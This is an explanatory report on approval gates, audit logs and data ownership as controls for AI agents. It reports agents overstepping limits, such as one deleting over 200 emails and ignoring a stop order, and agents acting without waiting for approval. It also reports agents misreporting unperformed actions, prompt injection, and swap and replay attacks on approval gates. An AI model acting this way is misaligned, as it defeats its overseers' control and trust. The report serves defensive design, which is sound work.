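# Approval gates, append-only audit logs and data ownership as conditions for trusting AI agents with business operations

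## What the three conditions are and where they come from

An AI agent is software in which a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools. Earlier chatbots answered questions and left people to act, whereas agents can send emails, change records, make payments and release software themselves. Businesses are repeatedly advised to insist on at least three conditions before handing over such work: a person approves sensitive or irreversible actions, every action goes into a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and the business keeps ownership of its data and of what the agent remembers.

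In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, finds no consensus on the definition of "agent", but notes that agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, distinguishes agents, which direct their own process, from older software, which follows a fixed script. This difference matters for control because nobody knows an agent's exact steps until it takes them. Ordinary refund software can also pay a customer without a clerk, but somebody wrote its steps and could check them in advance.

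### A refund agent at work

Suppose an online kitchenware shop uses an agent to handle customers' refund requests and write to suppliers. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own operations. The company that supplies the agent is the vendor.

A customer writes that a £45 kettle arrived cracked. A program around the model, called the harness, gives it the email and the shop's refund rules. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to run a specific function, here an order lookup. The harness runs the lookup and returns the result. The model then makes a second tool call, for a refund. The call's arguments, the values passed with it, are the order number, the amount and the card. The harness sends the call to the payment provider, which refunds the customer. Next the model drafts an email asking the supplier for a credit and saves a note that this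 is the third cracked kettle from that supplier in a month. The note goes into the agent's memory, the information it stores and reuses in later steps or sessions.

The model only produces text, and the harness turns that text into actions, so the harness is the natural place to block or record them. A tool call's arguments matter as much as the choice of tool. Refunds of £45 and £4,500 use the same tool call with one value changed, so approving "a refund" without seeing the amount is a weak check.

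The word "harness" has a narrower and a wider sense. Anthropic uses it for the instructions and guardrails that the model works under, and counts tools and environment separately. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, uses it for everything between the model's output and the outside world, including the parts that keep memory, check permissions and recover from interruptions. The wider sense is more useful for a business. Liu argues from it that approving a model should not count as approving every harness someone might build around it, because the harness determines what actions the model's output can trigger.

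### The fear behind each condition

An approval gate holds back an agent's action until an authorised person approves it. It is meant to prevent harmful actions that nobody can undo. If the agent refunds the wrong card, the shop may get its money back, but if it sends one supplier a rival supplier's prices, the shop can't take that information back. The agent need not be at fault in the ordinary sense. The consultancy Bain warns that a single planted paragraph in a supplier's email can redirect an agent to serve someone else's purposes, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. Speed makes these risks worse because, as Liu points out, agents can carry out long chains of actions faster than people can inspect them.

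An append-only log is a record to which a system can add entries that nobody can then change or remove. It addresses the worry that an agent will do something nobody can later reconstruct. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company needs to know what happened, whether it broke a rule, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues argue that most agent systems now in use don't allow a company to answer these questions confidently. Asking the agent is a poor substitute for a log, because agents sometimes report success for actions they never took, which Bain lists among the failures that ordinary monitoring misses. For example, a customer might receive an email promising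 a refund that the agent never issued.

The third fear concerns the agent's memory and develops more slowly. After a year, the shop's agent has built up notes on which customers claim often, which suppliers settle quickly and which exceptions the manager tends to allow. If those notes sit on the vendor's servers in a form that only the vendor's harness can use, the shop may be unable to see why its agent behaves as it does, and it can leave the vendor only by starting again. Chase (2026) argues in *Your harness, your memory* that a business that builds on a closed harness yields control of its agent's memory to a third party. Liu makes a related point about models, that a deployer tied to one supplier is exposed to its price rises, discontinued products and new terms of service. Being able to switch adds expense when the system is designed, but a deployer that can't switch faces the expense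 later, in a crisis.

### Separate hands

Little of this is new. Accountants have long tried to keep any one person from authorising a transaction, recording it and holding the asset, a principle they call segregation of duties. The current *Federal Internal Control Standards*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal government's auditor, states that management should divide the work of authorising transactions, processing and recording them, reviewing them and handling the assets, so that no individual controls every key part. Federal executive agencies must follow these standards. State and local bodies and nonprofits may also adopt them, according to GAO's guide, *The Green Book*.

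The *Segregation of Duties Handbook*, a guide for local governments, gives the example of Robert, who may handle cash but cannot adjust the ledger or move funds between accounts. The three colleagues who do those jobs have no access to customers' payments. If Robert pockets a payment, the books will no longer match the bank's records, and he cannot make them match.

Without any of the three conditions, the kitchenware shop's agent decides that the customer deserves a refund, holds the credentials to move the money, and writes the entry in the order record. Few managers would knowingly give one clerk all of these powers. An approval gate requires a person to authorise refunds, at least the ones that matter. A log that the agent cannot write to or edit at will takes record-keeping away from the agent.

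The two controls also work at different times. GAO distinguishes preventive controls, which aim to avoid an unwanted event, from detective controls, which aim to discover and correct it afterwards. An approval gate is preventive and a log is mostly detective. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally cheaper and are effective against fraud and improper payments. It adds that a detective control's effectiveness depends on how quickly the problem is corrected. If an action can't be reversed, correction may be impossible, so even a perfect log can't replace an approval gate.

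Segregation of duties has known weaknesses, which carry over to AI agents. GAO concedes that it cannot wholly prevent fraud, because two employees may collude. Similarly, if one model writes the refund request, the summary that the approver reads and the log entry, duties that are separate on the shop's organisation chart are not separate in practice.

Separation can also hold within each system but fail across them. In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) describe a hypothetical company where agents on four business platforms close deals, book revenue, buy services and set commissions. Every agent passes its access review. After nine months, an internal audit finds 87 cases in which the commission exceeded the profit on the deal, because no person had reviewed the whole chain. Their firm, PwC, sells help with this problem, but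 the reasoning holds without the numbers. The shop could approve every refund for cracked kettles while a separate purchasing agent, acting within its permissions, kept ordering more of them.

Data ownership fits this ancestry loosely. It resembles custody, the accountant's word for holding an asset, but custody concerns people inside one organisation and things that only one of them can hold at a time. GAO has managers count assets periodically and compare the count with the records, which can reveal a stolen banknote because the till is short. A count can't reveal that a vendor has copied the shop's customer file, because the original is unchanged. Ownership also doesn't separate duties, since the shop could own all its data and still let its agent authorise, pay and record. A closer ancestor in the same standards is the oversight of work that an organisation hands to outside service providers.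 That oversight covers supervising a supplier but not being able to leave one, a requirement that comes more from procurement than from bookkeeping.

### Why one condition is little use without the others

Say the shop has a rule that any refund above £200 needs a manager's approval, and its log lists every refund but has no field for approvals. An auditor who finds a £900 refund cannot tell whether anyone broke the rule, because even if a manager approved it, the log has no record of that. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable from the record" as a third possible audit result, alongside "complied" and "violated". They also prove that if a rule depends on a certain field, and none of the relevant entries contains that field, no number of other entries can settle whether the agent complied.

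A record that shows only the approval can also mislead. In another of their examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent tries again with different wording, and a person approves the second version. Someone who sees only the approved email cannot tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or got around a rule.

The log in turn depends on the third condition, data ownership. If the log exists only on the vendor's systems and the shop cannot retrieve it itself, the shop must ask the vendor for evidence in any dispute with a customer, and even in a dispute with the vendor. Part of the record can also be lost when harnesses shorten long histories so that the model can keep working. Liu warns that when a vendor does this out of sight, the deployer may be unable to inspect what was left out.

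Data ownership also depends on the audit log. Suppose the shop exports its agent's memory and finds a note that a supplier's bank details have changed. Owning the data lets the shop read the note, but only the log can show which email it came from.

### Who asks for the conditions, and who sells them

Several sources recommend these conditions, usually one or two at a time. Liu comes closest to recommending all three, in a list that includes approval gates, kept records of each run and replaceable suppliers. Bain recommends having a person confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions and keeping a tamperproof trail that a non-engineer can follow. IMDA recommends human approval at significant points and regular audits of whether that approval still works.

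In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom on adopting agents carefully. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, has focused on data. It drafted a contract clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and proposed a revision on 17 June, according to the law firm Venable's alert *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). PubKGroup reports that the proposed terms include government ownership of all data and custom developments, and a ban on training models with government data.

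Many of the people who recommend these controls also sell them, or sell advice about them. Anthropic's products let users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Bain observes that the major platforms now include much of the control machinery as standard. Chase's company, LangChain, offers an open alternative to the closed harnesses he criticises. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but it suggests that buyers should press vendors on how easily customers can leave. Approval buttons and logs help vendors sell agents, whereas easy departure makes it harder to keep customers, so one would expect vendors to be less forthcoming about it. Anthropic did, however, give away its Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data. When every brochure lists approvals and audit trails, a buyer learns almost nothing from seeing them there.

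### Real and nominal controls

A nominal control exists in a policy, a contract or a settings page, but doesn't change what the agent can do or what anyone can later find out. To distinguish nominal controls from real ones, auditors test design effectiveness and operating effectiveness under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing listed companies' controls over financial reporting. Design effectiveness is whether the control would prevent or detect the problem if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. Operating effectiveness is whether it does operate that way, and whether the person in charge of it has that authority and competence.

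The shop's £200 rule can fail in either way. If the limit applies to each refund separately, three refunds of £190 to the same card go through without approval, which is a fault in the design. If the requests go to a temporary worker who has no power to refuse them, the gate is nominal, even if its design is sound. The gate is also nominal if the manager has stopped reading the requests, and Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts.

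Where a rule is enforced matters more than how firmly it is worded. A model may not follow an instruction such as "Never refund more than £200 without asking". Liu reports that practitioners have told agents to write a plan and wait for approval, and have seen them carry out the plan without waiting. If the harness or the payment provider enforces the £200 limit, a larger refund can't go out without approval, whatever text the model produces. Bain similarly contrasts a rule that the platform enforces every time with a policy document that applies only when someone remembers to check it, and says of an untested stop mechanism that "at best, it's a hope".

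Logs and data ownership can also exist in name only. A log does if it consists of the agent's own account of its work. Bain's remedy is to check the log against the systems the agent touched, which for the shop means the payment provider's statement. Similarly, the shop may own its data under the contract but only be able to export it as a file that no other system can use.

AS 2201 also ranks the ways an auditor can gather evidence, from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. A vendor's answers to a security questionnaire are this weakest kind of evidence.

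The standard also allows a control to count as effective despite occasional lapses, because the auditor is looking for errors large enough to distort a company's accounts. A shop that lets an agent write to its suppliers can tolerate fewer lapses. One email with the wrong price list attached would never show up as a misstatement, but the shop could not take it back.

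## Which actions should wait for a person's approval

Before a business builds an approval gate, it must decide which of its agent's actions will wait for approval, because a manager who had to approve every step might as well do the work. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the joint guidance that CISA announced, assigns that decision to the system's designers or operators and advises against leaving it to the agent. It recommends classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

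### Singapore's triggers and levels

IMDA lists four kinds of action that can call for approval:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may create legal liability.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- Atypical actions, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
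- User-defined actions, such as purchases above an amount that the user chooses.

Taken literally, the list would stop the kitchenware shop's agent at almost every useful step, because its job is to pay refunds and write to people. The trigger for atypical actions requires a record of what is typical, which a shop that installed its agent last week doesn't have.

IMDA also describes four levels of human involvement, which make the list workable. At the first, where the agent has the least autonomy, it proposes actions and a person reviews each one. At the second, the person and agent work together, and the agent needs approval for significant steps such as any payment or database write. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps or failures, such as a payment over a set amount. At the fourth, a person only observes and may audit the work later. A £45 refund would need approval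 at the second level but not at the third.

The levels draw on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. On that view, a better model doesn't by itself justify fewer approvals.

### Two schemes in use

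Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can write, test and deploy software. IMDA reports its default settings:

| Action | Default treatment |
|---|---|
| Read files and list folders | No approval |
| Edit files | Approval, valid for that session only |
| Run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) | Approval, then permanent for that project or command |
| Fetch something over the network | Approval |
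| Call an external tool | Allow, ask or deny, according to rules, with a trust check when a new tool server first connects |

Users and organisations can loosen these defaults for a prototype, for example, or tighten them for a project with access to customer data. How long an approval lasts matters as much as whether one is needed. An approved shell command stays approved, although shell commands can alter or delete files, as edits can. Tencent therefore also monitors for suspicious commands. If a developer has approved a command that fetches documentation and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can request approval again.

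Dayos, a company that automates office software, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems.

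So some controls are stricter than approval, and others are looser. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a middle tier in which medium-risk actions go ahead with the operator's knowledge. The shop could use that tier for refunds between £50 and £200, which a manager might still recover if told the same day.

### How often agents do something irreversible

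The largest count comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which sampled 998,481 tool calls from the service that other companies' software uses to access Anthropic's models. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the data, so they had Claude classify each call in its context. By Claude's judgement, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person was involved in some way in 73%, and only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible.

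If one action in 125 is irreversible, a business could have a person check every irreversible action. But that share may be higher outside software engineering, which accounted for nearly half the calls, because sampling by call gives extra weight to agents that make long runs of small file edits. The shop's agent makes about four calls to deal with a cracked kettle, and two of them, the refund and the email to the supplier, are on IMDA's list of irreversible actions.

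The 73% is probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes said a person was involved when none was. Involvement is also a much looser idea than approval. People were involved in 67% of calls for highly complex tasks and 87% for the simplest, even though their involvement might seem more useful in complex tasks.

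More fundamentally, the researchers could classify only individual calls, because they had no reliable way to link calls into sessions. If ten calls each looked harmless but together did damage, all ten would be classified as harmless. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test, or whether a customer's staff reviewed the output later.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding product. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

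Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it is reasonable for code, because people can test code before release and a developer can interrupt an agent halfway through a bad edit. The conclusion is much weaker for irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an action has a probability p of being wrong, and a wrong action causes a loss L that nobody can undo. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. A review costs c and catches a wrong action with probability q, so with a review the expected total is c + p × (1 − q) × L. The review is worthwhile when it lowers the total, which happens when

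p × q × L > c.

An equivalent condition, for checking fields that software has read from financial documents, appears in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026).

Suppose 1% of the shop's refunds are wrong and each review takes four minutes of a manager's time, worth £2. If the manager catches half the wrong refunds, a review pays for itself when the irrecoverable loss from a wrong refund is above £400. If the manager catches only 13.6%, a figure explained under "Whether the person approving really decides", the threshold rises to about £1,470. These inputs are illustrative, and a business should substitute its own.

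L is the loss the shop can expect from a mistake after any recovery, which may differ from the amount on the screen. If the shop can usually recover a mistaken £900 refund, L may be £100, and the refund can go through without approval. Emailing one supplier's prices to its rival moves no money, but if it would cost the shop £5,000 in bargaining power, a review is worth its cost even with the less attentive manager.

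A worse reviewer should see fewer requests because the rule only compares a review with no review, and a poor review prevents little loss. The rule doesn't show that an action is safe to automate. At £1,470, with the less attentive manager, the expected loss is nearly £15 per action whether or not anyone reviews it. If that is too much, the shop needs a better reviewer or should bar the agent from the action, as Dayos does with security changes. Expected values are also a poor guide to a loss that would close the business, because a bankrupt shop can't make up the loss on later refunds.

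The shop should estimate p from past mistakes, not from the agent's confidence. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Some tended to act even when they were right little more than half the time, while others tended to pass the decision to a person even when they were right nine times in ten. Neither a model's size nor its architecture predicted how readily it passed decisions to a person.

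Some evidence supports ranking actions by the probability of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated agents with a fixed computing budget for checks. Seriously harmful failures occurred in 14.75% of tasks when the strongest checks went to the actions most likely to be wrong, and in 5.82% when they went to the actions with the highest product of probability and loss. However, the second method sent nearly twice as many actions to a person, and the simulation assumed that human approval removes 96% of failures. If the reviewer caught only 13.6%, much of the advantage might disappear.

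The rule leaves out at least three things. One is wrongful rejections, which *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes in a similar calculation. If the shop's manager also blocks 2% of valid refunds, and each wrongful rejection costs £20 in apologies and lost business, the £400 threshold rises to about £480.

The rule also doesn't account for attackers. It treats p and q as constant, but someone who plants instructions in a supplier's email can make a wrong action likely, word it to look routine, and keep the amount just below the threshold.

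The rule also assumes that q stays the same however many requests there are. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who starts to tire after 25 requests. In the model, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw 64% of all actions. Turan assumed the pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, but a shop that sets its threshold too low could still end up with less protection.

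### Actions that are hard to sort

**Small actions that add up.** A £45 refund is far below any of these thresholds. But an agent that has misread the refund policy may repeat the mistake forty times in a day, and the errors would total £1,800. Because the mistakes share one cause, the shop should treat the refunds as one action with L = £1,800. With the same inputs, a single £2 review of the batch is then worthwhile, even if the less attentive manager does it. The hard part is deciding whether to group actions by card, customer, supplier or day.

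Keeping a running total of risk is cruder, and it did badly in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues. They gave each task a budget of expected harm and required further checks once the agent had used it up. The share of tasks with a serious failure rose from 7.02% to 11.82% with the same amount of computing, because checks went to harmless actions that happened to come late. The simulation scored each action's harm separately, so this result isn't evidence against grouping actions that do damage together. A hard spending limit avoids having to sort harmful actions from harmless ones, but it is a safeguard beyond the three conditions.

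Letting an agent read files freely, as CodeBuddy does, is sensible if reading changes nothing, but it can still lead to leaks. *G-CARB* (2026) describes an agent that opens a confidential certificate, saves one detail from it in a note, and later emails that detail to an outsider. If each action is classified separately, the first two are harmless and the third is an ordinary email.

Requiring approval for every read would overwhelm the reviewer, so it is better to require it when data leaves the organisation. The joint guidance lists "network egress", meaning data leaving the organisation's network, as a point for human approval. Even a request to fetch a web page can carry private data in its address, which is a good reason to require approval for network requests, as Tencent does. The reviewer also needs to know where the content came from, since an email sending prices to a supplier looks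 much the same whether the prices are that supplier's own or a rival's.

**Actions that are reversible only in the database.** If the shop's agent changes the price of a £90 pan to £9, anyone can correct the field in seconds, but thirty customers may already have ordered the pan. IMDA warns that a change can become hard to reverse once it triggers obligations such as a contract or sale. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, but although a manager can withdraw an impostor's access, they can't undo what the impostor has already read. The useful test is whether anyone outside the system can act on the change before someone notices it.

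Whether an action needs approval also depends on context. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that resetting a database can be routine during development and catastrophic on a live system. In its tests of 13 models on coding tasks with hidden hazards, even the best model caused harmful violations in more than 54% of the tasks. A business therefore shouldn't rely on the model to check whether a database is live before resetting it.

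**New actions that no rule covers.** An agent that chooses its own steps will sooner or later choose one that nobody foresaw, and leaving it to decide whether to ask is risky. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios, first asking them to judge a proposed action and then having them carry out the task with tools. Every model asked the user less often when acting than when judging. The largest drop was from 47.5% of cases to 4.2%, although the two set-ups differed in several ways and the study could not isolate the cause.

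In another test, with explicit written rules, three of the models chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time. The cases were short and synthetic, so the result doesn't disprove the reports of agents that ignored an instruction to wait, but it suggests that writing the rule down is worth the effort. The three students who labelled the scenarios agreed only moderately on when an agent should go ahead, so somebody in the business has to decide.

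The business needs a default for actions its rules don't cover. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes first blocking what the rules forbid, then letting through what they allow, and sending everything else to a person. IMDA suggests blocking an action when no approval policy exists for it or when the supervisor is unreachable. Sending an action to a person takes up their attention, while blocking it may leave a customer waiting, so the shop might send these actions to a person during working hours and block them overnight.

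Either default works only if the rules describe the effects of actions and not just the tools used. Some agents operate a computer through its screen, as a person would, and use the same "click" tool for every button. A rule that allows clicking therefore also allows them to click the button that pays a supplier.

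## How an approval gate holds an action back

Deciding which actions need approval has no effect unless something makes the agent wait for that approval. The easiest method is to add a sentence to its instructions, such as "Ask the manager before refunding more than £200".

### Telling the agent to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent deleted more than 200 messages without asking. She ordered it to stop by instant message, but it did not stop, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it (Krebs on Security, 2026).

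Yue blamed compaction, in which a harness shortens a long history by summarising the older part. She said the size of the inbox triggered a compaction that dropped her instruction. Her explanation is plausible but unproven, and Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports only that she "believes" it. According to Barrientos, in *Meta AI Safety Expert Loses Control of Her Own AI Agent*, the agent wrote afterwards that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. That doesn't refute her, because an agent's account of itself is weak evidence and her later messages may have put the instruction back in its context.

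Yue had tested the agent on a small inbox for weeks, and called her trust in that trial a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). If compaction was the cause, the trial could not have revealed the fault, because the agent's history never grew long enough to need a summary.

Experiments show that compaction can lead models to break a rule they had followed. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, then a long stretch of harmless work, then a request that broke the rule. No model complied with the request while the whole history was visible. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs. For a limit on purchases above $100, which closely resembles the shop's refund rule, violations rose by 43 percentage points. The 30% rate is not typical, because Chen forced the summaries to be short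 and longer ones preserved the rule more often.

The effect of compaction depended on where the rule was placed. In a smaller test with three models, compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction and by 45 points when it was a note in memory. It made no difference when the rule was in the system message, which contains the standing instructions that a harness keeps in full.

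So the shop should at least put its rule in the system message, but that isn't enough either. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a system message that required explicit approval before any dangerous action. The models permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations, and one of them treated the words "please execute this" as approval. When Jing repeated cases five times, the answers agreed in only about 50% to 70% of them, depending on the model.

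The 78.1% figure should be read with caution because Jing counted a model's request for confirmation as permission, assuming that the agent would answer its own request. A person would presumably have refused some of these requests. But the assumption is fair for an agent without an approval gate, since nothing stops it from asking and then carrying on.

### Three things called approval

Most toolkits for building agents now include some approval feature, but "approval" can refer to very different mechanisms. *Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026), a guide to Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service, describes three teams that each claim to require human approval.

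The first team's system posts a card with an "Approve" button in a chat channel, but no process waits for the answer. If the kitchenware shop worked this way, the refund could reach the customer before the manager saw the card. In the second team's system, the calling program fills in a yes/no field in the request, so any program that can send the request can also approve it. The third team's system stops the run before the tool call executes and resumes it only after an identified person has decided. Bertram counts only the third as an approval gate.

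He proposes three tests:

- Did the run stop before the tool executed, and stay stopped if the server restarted?
- Did a named person, and not whoever held a shared key, make the decision?
- Does a record show what that person saw?

Foundry can pass the first test. A developer marks the refund function as always requiring approval. When the model calls it, the run ends without a final answer and returns an approval request, and the shop's own software later sends back "true" or "false". Microsoft's documentation, which Bertram quotes, states that an agent "can pause indefinitely for that reply without holding a request open". "Indefinitely" is too strong, because Bertram also warns of retention limits that end the wait. *Building AI Agents That Wait For Humans* (Sattiraju, 2026), also from Microsoft, describes an agent that analyses a fault at 2 a.m. and waits until 9 a.m. for approval, even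 if its process restarts in between. Another Microsoft article explains that the system saves checkpoints and resumes the run from them.

The other two tests are the customer's responsibility. Foundry has no approver role and no built-in record of approvals, according to Bertram, who used the documentation as of 9 November 2026. He also quotes Microsoft's warning that a shared key gives its holder full access, whatever roles the customer has assigned. If the shop leaves keys switched on, anyone who finds one can approve a refund, and no record will identify them. Switching keys off may take minutes or hours to take effect, so the shop should confirm that a request with the old key fails.

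A faulty gate may give no sign that anything is wrong. *Human-in-the-loop approvals* (2026), another guide for agents on Foundry, recommends checking that an approved action runs exactly once, that a rejected action never runs, and that later messages in the conversation don't run the action again.

### A £4,000 refund, step by step

A gate in the harness checks only the actions that pass through it, so an agent that can use web pages may be able to issue a refund there without calling the refund function. In *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026) propose putting the gate at the service that would carry out the action. Their design extends OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account without sharing the password.

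Suppose a cookery school asks the shop for £4,000 back on a delivery of damaged mixers. With a gate of this kind, the refund would go through seven steps:

1. **The model proposes the refund.** It produces a tool call with the order number, the amount and the school's card. No money moves.
2. **The payment service intercepts the call.** The harness sends the request with the agent's ordinary credential, which doesn't cover this refund. The service declines and returns a signed description of the refund, including the amount, the payee, a transaction number and an expiry time.
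3. **The harness suspends the run.** It saves the state of the work and stops.
4. **An identified person sees the exact arguments.** An authorisation server, the system that issues permissions, checks the signature and selects an approver under the shop's policy. The finance manager signs in and sees the amount and the card, taken from the signed description.
5. **The server issues a grant.** If the manager approves, the server creates a token that covers this refund and nothing else. The server may narrow what the payment service described but may not broaden it.
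6. **The payment service checks the arguments again.** The harness resumes the run and sends the request with the token. The service compares the request with the grant. If the amount is now £4,500, or the card is different, the refund fails.
7. **The grant expires.** The service marks the token as used, so a second attempt fails. An unused token soon lapses, after two minutes in the proposal's own example of a £5,000 payment.

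In step 4, the agent passes along the signed description but may not reword it. If it could, the manager might read "routine goodwill refund, within policy", a sentence an attacker could have planted in the customer's email. In *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, Holloran (2026) gives designers of approval screens the same advice: "Show the arguments, not the model's story".

Jing tested what happens without steps 6 and 7. The first version of Jing's gate checked a description of the intended action, not the file that would run. An attacker could therefore get approval for a harmless file, then swap in another and run it. Two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file Jing had planted. After Jing tied each approval to the file's exact contents, none of the seven swapped files ran. In a wider set of attacks on actions that already had approval, adding another check just before execution raised the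 share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

In a separate fault, one version of the gate could accept the same approval more than once, and it blocked only 77.8% of replay attempts. Making each approval single-use raised that to 100%. With a reusable approval, the shop could end up paying the cookery school twice.

The protocol is still a proposal, so the shop's payment provider may not support it. The shop could get much of the same protection by running its own small program that holds the payment credential and checks the grant before paying. The harness and the model would then have no credential to misuse.

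### Why a click in the chat window isn't a grant

Many agents ask for confirmation in their own interface. For example, a manager reads "Refund £4,000?" in the chat window and clicks "Yes", and the harness records that somebody using the manager's account agreed. The payment service receives the same request it would have received without the click, so it can't distinguish an approved refund from one sent because the harness malfunctioned or an attacker forged the confirmation.

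Section 10.7 of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* covers this case. The document (Kasselman et al., 2026) is a draft of best practices from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It allows agents to ask for confirmation while they work, but these confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Each one must be tied to a verifiable grant from the authorisation server. The agent should therefore turn the manager's "Yes" into a request to that server, which might notify the manager's phone and issue the grant only after the manager approves the request there.

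The existing protocol for such notifications doesn't fit agents well. Lombardo explains in *Assembly Required* that it is designed for software that asks for approval before it starts, whereas an agent often discovers the need halfway through a task. He presents the proposal by Rosomakho and colleagues, an IETF draft he co-authored, as an attempt to fill this gap. In their version, the payment service triggers the request when it receives a refund that needs approval.

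A grant is stronger evidence than a click, but it doesn't always mean that a person approved. OAuth also lets software obtain a token on its own behalf, and Rosomakho and colleagues allow an automated policy system to act as the approver. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) rules out the first case in a model policy for an agent that sends email. A signed-in person must approve each grant before the email goes out, and grants that the agent obtained for itself don't count. The grant must also name the recipient and contain a fingerprint of the attachment, a short code that changes if the file does.

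Another weakness is that an ordinary access token usually works for many transactions, as Kasselman and co-authors point out. An attacker who found one in a log file could start a new payment for a larger amount. A token tied to one transaction and its amount would not allow this.

### Batches, silence and refusal

One approval can cover several actions and still be tied to their exact arguments. Zhao's policy allows one grant to list several documents for one recipient, so that a person approves the batch once. When forty customers report the same fault, the shop could likewise avoid forty tedious requests by issuing a single grant for all the refunds, provided it lists every order, card and amount.

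Approving "all refunds under £50 today" grants a standing permission, like CodeBuddy's lasting approval of a shell command, even if the button looks the same as the one for a single refund. Nobody has seen the arguments, because most of them don't exist yet. The shop should judge the approval as a decision to let those refunds go out unreviewed.

Some approval gates refuse an action when nobody answers the request. *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?* (El Bruno, 2026) presents a sample for Microsoft's Agent Framework built on the principle "Silence is not consent". The program gives the user five seconds to reply and asks up to five times. It asks again if the answer is unclear, and refuses the action after the fifth failed attempt. Jing's gate also treats silence as refusal, and records that the refusal came from the timeout rather than a person.

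Five seconds is enough for a demonstration, but Sattiraju's agent waits overnight. The right length depends on how long the request will still make sense. Overnight, a colleague might refund the cookery school another way, and the manager would then approve a second payment. The shop can let a request wait for hours, but the payment service should check, when it executes the refund, that the order has not already been refunded. The grant can still expire quickly, because its time limit starts only after the manager approves.

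The harness also needs to distinguish a refusal from a timeout. Rosomakho and colleagues give them different error codes. If a request times out, the shop might send it again in the morning, but the agent should drop a refused request, or it could keep asking until somebody gives in. In El Bruno's sample, one refusal applies for the rest of the user's prompt, and the program limits how many rounds of approval the model can start.

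A gate should also refuse actions by default when it is broken. Jing tested this by deleting or corrupting the policy file, making the log unwritable and introducing other faults. Although the system was built with this danger in mind, the gate refused in only 87.5% of these cases.

### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose the shop's refund agent must hand any refund above £1,000 to a finance agent, which then asks for approval. The approver could be the customer service manager who runs the refund agent, or the accountant who runs the finance agent. A badly designed system might accept the refund agent's request as the approval.

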